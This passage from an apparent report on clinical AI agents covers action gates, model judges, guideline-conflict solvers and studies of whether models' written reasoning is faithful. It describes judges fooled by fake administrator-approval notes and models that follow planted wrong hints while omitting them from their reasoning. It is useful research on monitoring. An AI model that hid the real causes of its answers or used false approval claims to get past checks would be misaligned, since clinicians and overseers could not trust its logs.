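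A gate can't enforce a rule such as "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because the confirmation hasn't happened when the payment comes up for approval. If the gate lets the payment through, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it may stop a proper transaction. The clinical equivalent is a rule that every patient who takes warfarin with the antibiotic must have an early INR test. A gate can refuse the antibiotic until someone books the test, but it can't make the patient turn up, so the rule also requires follow-up. ClinGuard's design includes deadlines for this purpose. For example, if a nursing facility does not acknowledge a referral within four hours, the case goes to a case manager.

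Ray also considers gates in which a language model has to judge whether an action breaks a rule. As with a monitor that reads reasoning, catching more violations means blocking more harmless actions, and no further processing of the same information can avoid this trade-off.

A check strict enough to catch most harmful actions can also block many legitimate ones. Ray had 23 models judge 97 legitimate requests and 35 malicious ones from AgentDojo, a security benchmark with no medical content. With a threshold meant to miss at most 10% of malicious requests, one model missed about 1% but blocked 78% of the legitimate ones. With a 5% target, the method set every model's threshold so strictly that it blocked every request, probably because there were too few malicious examples to justify a looser one. A hospital with only a few dozen labelled conflicts would have the same problem.

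Ray then let an agent work with a gate in place. Over 949 runs, the stricter of two gates cut successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4%, but it also stopped 78% of the agent's calls and reduced task completion from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a smaller paired comparison, the gate prevented 34 attacks, but 5 others succeeded only when the gate was there. Ray takes this as proof that blocking changes what an agent does next. An agent whose order is blocked may try another drug or another route, so to predict a gate's effect, a hospital has to test it together with the agent, not just run it over old logs.

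Model judges can also be misled by claims of approval. When Ray added a short note claiming that an administrator had already approved the request, 8 of 11 models missed significantly more malicious requests, with increases of 20 to 60 percentage points. Fixed rules that ignore such notes don't have this weakness, which is a good reason to use them wherever a rule can be written precisely.

### Finding contradictions between guidelines

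Medical guidelines are the obvious source for the rules, but they can contradict each other, particularly for patients with several diseases, because separate specialist societies write them. A gate that enforced all of them might block every option.

*Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (Xie and Du, 2026) describes a system that looks for these contradictions in advance. Language-model agents translate each recommendation into a rule with a condition and an action. One agent matches diseases and drugs to standard codes, another turns them into logical statements, and a third assembles the rule. The rules are then checked by a satisfiability solver, a program that determines whether any set of values can make a group of logical statements true at once.

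For example, one rule recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor (a diabetes drug that also protects the kidneys) for patients with type 2 diabetes and moderately reduced kidney function. Another forbids the drug for patients with symptomatic low blood pressure. The solver finds that both rules could apply to the same patient, in which case they would conflict. Xie and Du call this a local conflict because it affects only patients to whom both rules apply.

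They applied the system to 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors. After experts had corrected the translated rules, the solver found 2,442 local conflicts, 115 pairs in which a specific rule clashed with a more general one, and 37 pairs that gave opposite advice for exactly the same patients. Local conflicts made up about 94% of the total, although the paper's summary gives 90.6%. The paper's definition of "conflict" is also rather broad. It includes, for example, a pair of rules that a clinician could follow together without difficulty, one forbidding metformin when kidney function is very low and the other advising against it when kidney function is somewhat low.

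Xie and Du measured accuracy by comparing the fully automatic system with four language models on 226 pairs of rules, of which 97 were conflicts, 69 were redundant and 60 were unrelated. The F1 score combines precision and recall (also called sensitivity).

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation plus solver | 0.826 | 0.898 | 0.861 |
| GPT-5 | 0.750 | 0.186 | 0.298 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.500 | 0.144 | 0.224 |
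| Qwen-Max | 0.750 | 0.093 | 0.165 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.727 | 0.082 | 0.148 |

The gap is large, but the comparison favours the solver. The test pairs came from the system's own output, which experts then corrected, so the test may leave out conflicts that the system missed. Only 20 of the 97 conflicts in the test were local, although nearly all the conflicts in the guidelines were. The language models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

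Translating recommendations into rules is the weakest part. An expert co-author checked 565 rules and found 80.1% correct. The most common error was lost context. For example, a recommendation in a chapter on type 2 diabetes might become a rule for all patients because the sentence itself doesn't mention diabetes. The solver would then reach a wrong conclusion even though its logic was valid.

The system also compares guidelines rather than agents' actions, and it might miss the warfarin conflict. It treats two rules as independent unless they concern the same drug or treatment. "Give trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for this infection" and "continue warfarin" share no drug, so the system would find the conflict only if the collection also contained a rule such as "avoid trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole in patients who take warfarin". The solver is best suited to preparing a gate's rules, by showing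 clinicians where they need to decide which recommendation takes priority.

### Harms that no rule covers

That dependence on a third rule raises the main objection to gates, which is that they catch only what someone has thought to write a rule for. Medicine has far more exceptions than any hospital can write down, and rules go out of date. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that every rule needs an owner and regular review, and that ClinGuard can record this work but cannot supply the staff to do it. They also require that each new rule be tested before it can block anything, using cases it must catch, cases it must leave alone, and cases in which it must report that it cannot decide.

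Defenders of gates reply that the system doesn't need a rule for every situation if it passes uncertain cases to a person. ClinGuard does this when a measurement is missing, when its classifier is unsure, or when something unexpected happens, such as a patient leaving against medical advice. This is a reasonable answer, but it can leave clinicians with many messages to review. In the load test, all 674 proposals ended in an escalation or a veto, and only about a fifth of them had broken a rule serious enough to block the action. Clinicians may not read such messages carefully after the first few hundred.

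Escalation also works only if something signals that the system is uncertain. If nobody has encoded an interaction between two drugs, the order can be complete, well sourced and within policy, and the gates will approve it without escalating it. An order that conflicts with the uncoded amoxicillin rash would pass in the same way, because the rash is mentioned only in an old clinic note and the agent's stated reasoning.

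## Do reasoning logs show why a clinical model answered as it did?

When no rule covers a harm, as with the uncoded rash, the agent's stated reasoning may contain the only sign of it. A monitor can use that reasoning even if it is unfaithful, but a hospital investigating an error wants to know why the agent made it. In the warfarin case, the anticoagulation agent wrote that the INR was stable and no other drug interacted. The hospital can conclude that these were the agent's reasons, and that an up-to-date medication list would have changed its decision, only if the stated reasoning is faithful. Experiments on medical models give good grounds to doubt that such reasoning is faithful, although several of the most striking figures are weaker evidence than they appear.

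### How researchers test faithfulness

In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg defined faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the process behind an output. They wanted researchers to grade it on a scale rather than pass or fail it. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, whose team proposed the clinical scoring rubric, describe this position in their review, *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026).

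In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list four requirements for a model's stated reasoning to explain its answer. Each step must be causally relevant, so that changing it could change the answer. The answer must depend on the reasoning and not on a hidden cause. The reasoning must include every critical cause, and it must be sound by standards such as logic. They are less firm about soundness, because a model can reason badly and still report its reasoning accurately.

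Reading a model's reasoning log can't establish what caused its answer, so researchers change the prompt or the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. Two of the main methods date from 2023. Turpin and colleagues planted hidden cues in the prompt, for example by ordering the options so that the correct one was always B. The models often then chose B when it was wrong. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36%, yet the written explanations never mentioned the ordering. Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short, paraphrased it or deleted steps, and checked whether the answer changed. Other researchers edit the question and check whether the reasoning and the answer both change.

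### The perturbation audit of August 2026

*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the largest medical test, combined edits to the question with edits to the reasoning. It collected about 364,000 responses from 14 models on four benchmarks of medical questions. (This team is not the one that surveyed clinical agents.) Eleven of the models were open, meaning anyone can download them. Four of those had extra medical training and two had training in long reasoning. The three closed models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, are available to researchers only through the developer's service.

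The audit used 30 kinds of edit, 17 to the reasoning and 13 to the question. Edits to the question included changing the patient's age or sex, negating a finding ("reports fever" became "does not report fever") and replacing a word for severity with its opposite.

In one example, the team asked Llama-3.1-8B which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. The model reasoned about acute mountain sickness and correctly chose acetazolamide. When the team changed "acute" to "chronic", the model began its new reasoning by describing mountain sickness as "also known as acute mountain sickness" and chose acetazolamide again. It had reasoned about the original question, although the new prompt did not contain it.

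The main measure is the chain-decoupling rate, the probability that the reasoning does not register an edit and the answer also stays the same. Xu and colleagues calculated it for the 11 open models, using the edits to age or sex, negation and severity. The results were:

| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning registered the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning did not register the edit | 72.9% | 16.6% |

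The paper gives the 72.9%, the 2.9% and a total of 10.5% for the top row, and the other two figures follow by subtraction.

Two further tests seemed to support the same conclusion. When the team damaged a model's reasoning and let the model continue from there, the median change in accuracy was about zero, and 11 of the 14 models stayed within 1.6 percentage points of their original accuracy. The nine open models without special training in reasoning also did no better when they reasoned in writing than when they answered directly. The median difference was 0.4 points in favour of answering directly, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 12.1 points lower when it reasoned.

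Xu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning was largely "decorative", meaning that it did not drive the answer. This is a weaker claim than calling it unfaithful, which would also require the text to misdescribe what did. They accept that decorative text could still help a reader check an answer.

### What an unchanged answer means

A model may be right to keep its answer after a question is edited. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions, and by their ratings the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them. That figure includes questions they rated as ambiguous, and they often disagreed about which questions were ambiguous, but they never both said that the correct answer had clearly changed. Even in the mountain sickness example, acetazolamide may still be the best of the four options, because doctors also use it for the chronic form.

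The argument therefore depends on whether the reasoning reflected the edit. The team first applied a simple rule that searched for the new word. In a hand-checked sample, the rule found 97% of the cases where the reasoning reflected the edit, but only about half of the cases it counted were correct. A language model that judged by meaning instead of wording gave a decoupling rate of 74.3%, so the choice of method made little difference to the result.

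Neither method can detect when a model considers the change, finds it irrelevant and says nothing. A doctor who reads that the patient is a man rather than a woman may rightly see no reason to mention it. Age and sex swaps probably make up much of the sample, since they applied to 87% of the questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on US licensing exams. A careful reader would be more likely to mention negated findings, so the rate for those alone could be quite different.

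A cleaner test would use edits that do change the correct answer. Jiang and colleagues describe one, MamaBench, which has 217 pairs of maternal and child health cases. The cases in each pair differ in a single clinical detail that changes the diagnosis. Its developers found that models tended to keep giving the diagnosis that fitted the original version. But MamaBench scores only the answers, not the reasoning, so combining the two designs would be more informative than using either alone.

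The test with damaged reasoning is also ambiguous, because the model still has the question and can solve the problem again without the damaged text. The damaged step may still have mattered the first time. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that still answers 12 for the square root of 144 after someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12", because it can reach the answer in more than one way. Steady accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers, since some may go from right to wrong while others go from wrong to right.

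The choice of models also limits the result. All 11 open models are small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). For the closed models, the team had stored only the answers, so it could not calculate a decoupling rate. The closed models' answers changed after 5% to 10% of the edits that altered clinical evidence. This could mean that the reasoning had little effect on the answers, or that most of the edits should not have changed them.

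A low decoupling rate is not necessarily a good sign either. Meditron-7B had the lowest rate, at 25.6%, but mainly because it changed its answer without registering the edit in more than half of the cases. Its accuracy was 24%, about the same as guessing. A small version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, is the more convincing exception, with a rate of 50.9%.

The clinicians also reviewed 75 answers that had changed after an edit, and both judged 10 of them harmful. In one, the model reclassified a case that looked like sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, as non-urgent after the patient's demographic details were edited. These harmful changes are the finding that most directly concerns patients, and it does not depend on whether the logged reasoning was faithful.

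### Removing the evidence that a model cites

If a model relied on a symptom as it says it did, hiding that symptom should affect its answer. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested this in March 2026 with 100 MedQA questions and three closed models (ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each model gave an answer and up to five reasoning steps, and had to support each step with an exact quotation from the question. The team then replaced one quotation at a time in the question with "REDACTED" and asked the model again.

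Jiang and colleagues describe this as redacting the reasoning, but they redact text from the question. The experiment therefore shows whether a model needed the evidence it cited, not whether it needed to write down the reasoning step.

Only about 10% of the redactions changed the answer, which may have a harmless explanation. In one question, a six-month-old boy has had repeated bacterial infections and has light skin, silver hair and large vacuoles containing microbes in his white blood cells. The correct diagnosis is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disease. If the silver hair is redacted, the other findings still point to that diagnosis, and a good doctor would keep it too. As Jiang and colleagues point out, removing one item at a time cannot distinguish evidence that a model ignored from evidence that the remaining text duplicates. Afolabi and colleagues accept that the 10%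 is a lower bound.

They also report that redaction helped more often than it harmed, but this is weak evidence against the reasoning. They compared the share of wrong answers that became right with the share of right answers that became wrong. The models had answered only 8 to 14 of the 100 questions wrongly, so the first share depends on very few questions, and the difference was statistically clear only for ChatGPT. Overall accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points, so redaction changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

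Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test in September 2026 on six other models and 150 MedQA questions. Each model named the clinical concepts behind its answer, usually five. The researchers removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. The causal faithfulness score is the share of cited concepts whose removal changed the answer:

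CFS = (number of cited concepts whose removal changes the answer) / (number of cited concepts).

In the paper's worked example, GPT-4o-mini diagnosed DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, in a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect. Its answer changed when the researchers removed the heart defect, the name of the syndrome or the low level of parathyroid hormone, but not when they removed the facial features or the mother's substance use. Three of the five removals changed the answer, so the score was 0.6. The average score across all models and questions was 0.233.

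Correct answers scored lower than incorrect ones (0.212 against 0.398), which Bolla and colleagues call the correctness paradox. They think models often reach correct answers by a shortcut and then add plausible clinical language.

Wrong answers could instead score higher simply because they are less stable. The score counts any change of answer, and an unsure model may change its answer after almost any disturbance. Models are also wrong more often when they are unsure.

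The researchers also reworded each question without changing its meaning, so the study's data allow a rough check. The table compares how often each model's answer changed.

| Model | After removal of a cited concept | After a harmless rewording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 28% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32-billion-parameter version) | 33% | 14% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 14% |
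| MedGemma-27B | 23% | 10% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 28% | 51% |

For three of the six models, rewording the question changed the answer at least as often as removing a concept that the model had cited, so their scores are no evidence that the cited concepts mattered. For the other three, removing the concept changed the answer more often, so the cited concepts probably influenced the answers. The comparison is imperfect because rewording alters the whole question and may accidentally change its content. A better control would remove a detail of similar length that the model had not cited.

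The paradox may thus arise only because correct answers are harder to change. The explanations could still be unfaithful, since a correct answer can be stable for reasons that the explanation leaves out. But it would be a mistake to prefer a model because its answers change more easily.

### Agreement between models

Bolla and colleagues also warn against trusting a model because it keeps giving the same answer or because other models agree with it. Models that gave the same answer in most of ten runs tended to have lower faithfulness scores (a correlation of −0.466). Instability could also explain this result, because a model that gives the same answer every time will tend to give it after a deletion as well.

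Pairs of models chose the same answer 81.2% of the time, but their lists of concepts overlapped by only 8.8%. The overlap is the number of shared concepts divided by the number of distinct concepts across both lists, so two lists of five with one concept in common would score 1/9, or about 11%. MiniMax and MedGemma agreed on 94% of answers, with an overlap of 9.3%. A clinician who saw two models choose the same diagnosis would usually be wrong to assume that they had relied on the same evidence.

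When the researchers ran a single model repeatedly on the same question, its lists of reasons overlapped by only about 3% to 14%, depending on the model. Two models therefore agree about as much with each other as one model does with itself, so the low overlap between models doesn't show that they had different reasons. Different wording may explain part of the variation, if the comparison treats "heart defect" and "cardiac anomaly" as different concepts. The rest is a problem for anyone who reads a single log, because if a model gives the same answer ten times with ten different lists of reasons, no one list is likely to be the full explanation.

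### Hints that models follow without mentioning

Redundant evidence cannot explain the results of the hint tests. Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct. The three closed models answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly without the hint, but with it they chose the suggested wrong option in most cases.

| Model | Chose the wrong option in the hint | Fall in accuracy | Mentioned the hint |
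|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | almost never |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | almost never |

This is the best evidence in the medical studies that a model's stated reasoning can leave out the decisive cause of its answer. The models usually answered correctly without the hint, so it must have caused most of the wrong answers, yet two of the three hardly ever mentioned it. Claude acknowledged the hint more often but followed it just as readily, so a decision can be unsafe even when the log accurately reports what influenced it.

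The test is artificial, and a model trained to follow instructions may treat such a line as an instruction. But hospitals often produce milder versions, such as a referral letter that names the wrong disease. The three models date from 2025, but OpenAI found a similar pattern in GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The patient's opinion shifted the model's answers, but the reasons it gave appeared independent of that opinion.

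The team also tried an ordering cue like the one from 2023, with the correct option always at B in the examples, but the models wrongly chose B only 1% to 2% of the time when the correct answer was elsewhere. Newer models may be less sensitive to this cue, though Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini lost 38.8 points of accuracy when they shuffled the options. That drop could come from a preference for certain positions or from memorised questions.

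A careful reader would not reliably notice when an explanation leaves out a hint that the model used. In a separate part of the study by Afolabi and colleagues, five physicians and ten laypeople rated the models' replies to 30 real health questions from an online forum. The physicians saw clear differences between the models, while the laypeople rated them all about equally well. Medical knowledge helps a reader judge whether an explanation is accurate and complete, but an accurate explanation for a diagnosis looks the same whether or not the diagnosis came from a hint.

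### Written reasoning on real clinical text

Most medical records are longer and messier than exam questions. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks built from health records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. (This team, mainly at Harvard Medical School, is different from the Duke team and the team that tested prescribing agents.) The tasks included classifying notes, extracting facts and answering questions. Each model did every task twice, once told to give only the answer and once told to reason step by step first.

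Step-by-step reasoning lowered the average scores of 82 of the 95 models. The strongest models lost little (Gemini 2.5 Flash 1.6 points, DeepSeek-R1 2.1 and GPT-4o 3.5), and weaker models generally lost more. The loss grew with the length of the reasoning, even when the team compared both methods on the same items. The loss was smaller when the reasoning mentioned more of the medical concepts in the source text. Reasoning that ended in a wrong answer contained more numbers, units and laboratory abbreviations.

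The study measures accuracy, not faithfulness, but it complicates the claim that written reasoning has no effect on a model's answers. If asking for the reasoning lowers scores, then writing it must have changed some of the outputs. Part of the drop may have occurred because some models failed to give a usable response in more than a tenth of cases when they had to reason first. DeepSeek-R1 also reasons before it answers by default, so for that model the study does not really compare reasoning with no reasoning.

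A hospital that makes its agents reason for longer so they are easier to monitor could therefore make them less accurate on records full of drug doses and test results. It should measure both ease of monitoring and accuracy on its own tasks before changing the setting.

### Is the written reasoning an explanation?

The medical experiments are part of a wider dispute about relying on a model's written reasoning as an explanation. Barez and colleagues argue in a position paper that nobody should do so without further checks. In the current version, their updated count is that 14 of 35 medical AI papers rely on written reasoning as an explanation.

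Their argument rests partly on hints and partly on errors that models correct without comment. A model may calculate one side of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13, then use 13 in the next step and reach the correct result. The written steps do not lead to that result, so some other computation must have produced it. In another case, researchers who examined a model's internal workings found that it added 36 and 59 partly by recalling the approximate size of such sums. When asked how it had added them, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

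Barez and colleagues think this mismatch may be hard to remove because a transformer processes many pieces of information in parallel, while a written explanation can follow only one line of thought at a time.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, start from the same fact, that any short text must omit most of a parallel computation, but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that an omitted hint may show only that the explanation is incomplete, yet the hint test marks the whole explanation as unfaithful even if everything in it is true.

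The researchers tested three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on non-medical questions. At least 80% of the explanations were unfaithful by the hint test. The researchers then applied other tests to the same explanations. When they replaced the reasoning with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one. In those cases, the reasoning had affected the answer even though it never mentioned the hint. In another test, they trained a model to forget the content of a single reasoning step and checked whether its answer changed. For one model, at least half of the explanations they could test this way contained a step that affected the answer.

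They also asked what would happen if a model had more than one chance to explain itself. They generated 128 responses to each question and kept the n responses that followed the hint, of which c mentioned it. The chance that at least one of k responses drawn from these mentions the hint is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the figure for one model came close to 0.9 with 16 responses, while the other two models stayed below 0.5. When the hint was hidden in formatting or data tags, extra responses made almost no difference.

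Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign of incompleteness, since the models could mention the hint but often didn't. That is reasonable, but the figure of 0.9 doesn't mean that any one log is likely to mention the hint. A model that mentions it in one response out of eight has a 1 − (7/8)^16 = 88% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 independent responses. A pharmacist who reads one log from that model would still find no mention of the hint seven times out of eight.

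Their other main finding is that a hint can affect the answer by shaping the reasoning, even if the reasoning never mentions it. For example, after reading a referral letter that suggests pneumonia, an agent might write at length about the cough and the crackles in the chest, hardly mention the swollen leg, and so diagnose pneumonia. Its text would show how it reached the diagnosis but not why it emphasized the chest symptoms.

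Barez and colleagues acknowledge that hint tests can overstate the problem but argue that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is still dangerous. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all written reasoning is faithful, and Barez and colleagues want people to keep using such reasoning for communication and monitoring. Both agree that a faithful explanation may leave things out, and they differ mainly over how strongly an omitted hint indicates unfaithfulness.

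For a hospital, the answer depends on what the log omits. It does no harm if an agent fails to mention that it recognised a textbook case. But if the agent doesn't mention that it relied on a wrong diagnosis in the referral letter, an investigator will look for the fault in its medical knowledge, and the hospital would fix the wrong thing even if the rest of the log were true.

Barez and colleagues defend faithfulness as a standard for models, even though doctors also give tidy accounts of decisions they made for other reasons. They argue that in critical fields people can check a human expert's account against documents, but users of AI often fail to check a model's reasoning this way. They add that training can teach a model to hide its aims, which people are not normally trained to do.

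### The measured rate depends on the classifier

The results of hint tests also depend on how researchers decide whether an explanation acknowledges the hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compares three ways of deciding this, using 10,276 responses in which a hint had changed the answer. The responses came from 12 open models answering general and scientific questions. A keyword search found that 74.4% acknowledged the hint. The same search followed by a panel of three language models gave 82.6%, and a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, gave 69.7%.

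The gap was widest for hints that appealed to someone's opinion. The search with the panel judged 97.3% of these responses faithful, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged 53.9% faithful. The two methods disagreed on 885 responses, and in 883 of them Claude Sonnet 4 judged the response unfaithful when the search with the panel did not.

The keyword rules explain much of this. *Lie to Me* (2026), the companion study, lists phrases such as "professor suggests" and "according to the expert", and counts an explanation as faithful if it contains any of them. Suppose a model writes, "The professor suggests B, but I will work it out myself," and then argues for B. The keyword search counts this as acknowledging the hint, but a stricter judge would say that the model mentioned the hint and denied relying on it.

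The choice of classifier can reverse a comparison between models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the keyword search with the panel but seventh under Claude Sonnet 4, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. A hospital therefore cannot compare two vendors' faithfulness rates unless both vendors used the same classifier and similar hints. The same caution applies to the 51% that Afolabi and colleagues report for Claude, since they also searched for keywords. The classifier is less likely to explain their near-zero rates for ChatGPT and Gemini, because manual spot checks agreed with it, although it could still have missed very subtle acknowledgements.

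### From exam questions to agents that use tools

Apart from the work on clinical text, the medical experiments on reasoning described here use multiple-choice questions. The model in these experiments receives all the facts at once, writes a short text and picks a letter, whereas an agent decides what to read, waits for the results and passes its conclusions to other agents. The percentages from exam questions therefore cannot be used to estimate how many of an agent's logs are unfaithful.

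Clinical agents may well depend more on what they read and write than models answering exam questions do. A model can answer many exam questions from memory. Afolabi and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option in MedQA questions with "None of the other answers", and accuracy fell substantially in every model. An agent has to look up a patient's kidney result from this morning, because the result can't be in its training data. The necessity argument may also be stronger for a long task, if the agent writes down a creatinine value at one step and uses it to calculate a dose several steps later. Barez and colleagues accept that the argument can hold for complex tasks, and recommend judging faithfulness task by task.

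Other findings probably do carry over, especially those on hints. An agent receives other agents' messages in its prompt, much as the models received the hint. It could adopt another agent's wrong suggestion and justify it in a way that looks independent. An auditor that reads the exchange would then see each agent give its own reasons, and could mistake the second agent's agreement for confirmation.

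An agent's written reasoning can also influence the next agent even if it did not influence the first agent's own answer. In the variant of the warfarin case where the medication list omits warfarin, the infection agent may have chosen its antibiotic before it wrote "no significant interactions". That statement would then not explain the choice, but the discharge agent still relies on it. A test that measures only the effect on the writer's own answer would miss this influence.

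A trace provides evidence that exam questions lack because it records what the agent received. In the original warfarin case, the anticoagulation agent had received version 12 of the medication list, which contained no antibiotic. Whatever its real reasons were, it cannot have considered the new prescription and dismissed it. However, a record that an agent received a list does not show that the agent used it.

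Jiang and colleagues report that there is still no faithfulness test that works on free text and on records that change over time. Afolabi and colleagues suggest testing whether models notice and acknowledge contradictory vital signs or information from two different patients, a problem similar to conflict between agents.

A hospital could adapt the method to its own traces. The following example, including its numbers, is invented. An engineer takes the recorded warfarin run, replaces version 12 of the medication list with version 13, which includes the antibiotic, and reruns the anticoagulation agent 30 times from the point where it made its decision. The engineer also does 30 runs with the old list and 30 with the old list plus a harmless skin cream, to see how often any small change alters the plan. If the agent books an early INR test in 3 runs with the old list, 4 with the cream and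 26 with the antibiotic, then the antibiotic clearly affects its decision. Unlike most of the edits in the audit by Xu and colleagues, this one changes the correct action, so an agent that ignored it would be making a mistake.

The engineer would next read the reasoning in the 26 runs. If the antibiotic appears in nearly all of them, the log is a good guide to this kind of decision. If the stated reasoning is mostly that the INR is stable and an early test is prudent, the agent is responding to something it does not report, and its logs deserve less trust in future investigations.

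This kind of test is harder when the agent takes many steps. Once the agent responds to the new list, it may call different tools and send different messages, so the engineer can compare the final orders but not the steps one by one. The result also shows only how the agent tends to behave with each list. It would justify making the agent reread the medication list before it books a test, but it could not prove that the sentence about interactions caused the late test on the day of the error.

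## Checking the written reasoning against the model's internal activity

Rerunning an agent with a changed medication list can show that the list affects its plan, but not how the model got from the list to the plan. For the same reason, Xu and colleagues could not distinguish a model that overlooked an edit from one that judged the edit irrelevant and wrote nothing about it. Researchers who have a copy of the model can look for the difference in the numbers the model computes.

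### Activations, features and probes

A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which every layer updates. Activations exist only while the model runs, and an agent's trace doesn't normally include them. They are hard to interpret directly because a single artificial neuron usually responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to something a person can name, such as pregnancy or high blood pressure.

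A probe is a small classifier that estimates from the activations whether one chosen property is present. A simple probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of activations at one point in the model, w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose a hospital wants to know when a wrong diagnosis in a referral letter has swayed an agent. An engineer could collect several hundred runs in which the letter changed the answer and several hundred in which it did not, save the activations, and fit w and b. Each later check would take very little computation, so the probe could run on every step of every agent.

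*Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) uses probes to look for motivated reasoning, in which a model constructs steps towards an answer it already favours. It tests for this before and after the model writes its reasoning. Detecting it beforehand would be more useful on a ward, because the software could intervene before a clinician saw a persuasive justification.

A probe's reliability depends on its labels, and unfaithful reasoning is hard to label. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), which uses general reasoning and mathematics benchmarks, documents a discrepancy in what one benchmark's labels meant. It also concludes that metric-based detection of unfaithful reasoning fails in cases where models are wrong, which are the ones a hospital most needs to catch.

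A probe may also learn to detect the wrong feature. If every hint in its training data began "a professor thinks", it could score perfectly by detecting mentions of a professor, then miss the hint in the referral letter. Testing it on more hints of the same kind would not reveal the problem. A hospital should therefore ask how accurate the probe is on specialties, record styles and kinds of hint absent from its training data, rather than rely on an accuracy figure from mathematics problems.

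Even an accurate probe shows only that a piece of information is present in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that a model may encode information it doesn't use. A probe might detect "patient takes warfarin" in the discharge agent's activations even if that information had no effect on the agent's orders.

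### How an attribution graph is built and tested

An attribution graph is an attempt to trace what caused a model to produce one particular token. It maps the features involved, with arrows showing how each feature influenced the next. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed the method at the AI company Anthropic and describe it in *Circuit Tracing* (2025).

They first train a substitute for part of the model. It learns to reproduce the output of the model's neurons from a large set of features, of which only a few are active at once. They then run the original model on one prompt and record which features are active. Wherever the substitute's output differs from the original's, they add an error term to make up the difference. They also hold the attention patterns fixed. (Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information from one token to another.)

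With those parts fixed, the influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is the activity of the source feature and w(s→t) is the strength of its link to the target. The target's total input is the sum of its incoming arrows. With invented numbers, a pregnancy feature with activity 3 and a link of 0.5 contributes 1.5 to a feature for some diagnosis, and a blood pressure feature with activity 2 and a link of 0.4 contributes 0.8. Pregnancy is then the stronger cause.

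Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A pruning program typically removes about nine-tenths of the features and other nodes, and the remaining graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour. Researchers then group related features by hand and label the groups.

The graph describes the substitute, which may work differently from the original model. To test the graph, the researchers suppress one group of features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

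### A diagnosis in the activations

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. One prompt described a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, a blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. The model had to name the one other symptom it would ask about. It chose visual disturbances, and its next most likely answer was protein in the urine. Both are signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

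The prompt did not contain the word "pre-eclampsia", but features for the condition were active before the model answered. The pregnancy features contributed most to this activity, followed by the blood pressure features. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disease, which could also explain the pain, were active at the same time. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model instead asked about decreased appetite, a common symptom of those other conditions. The pre-eclampsia features had therefore influenced its original question. After asking that question, the model wrote that the case strongly suggested pre-eclampsia, so its stated reason matched at least part of its internal activity.

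This is a textbook case, and Lindsey and colleagues present it only as a proof of concept. In another of their cases, which is less reassuring, a 45-year-old man had a month of fatigue and breathlessness, with swollen ankles by evening. The model chose to ask about chest pain and gave the sensible rationale that chest pain could indicate an acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart) and would make the case more urgent. In the graph, the ankle swelling and breathlessness fed into features for heart failure, as expected, but the features for acute coronary syndrome received only weak input from any of the listed symptoms. The researchers could not tell whether the model had compared the two diagnoses or taken the urgency into account, although a clinician who read only the rationale would have no reason to doubt it.

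### Faithful and invented calculations

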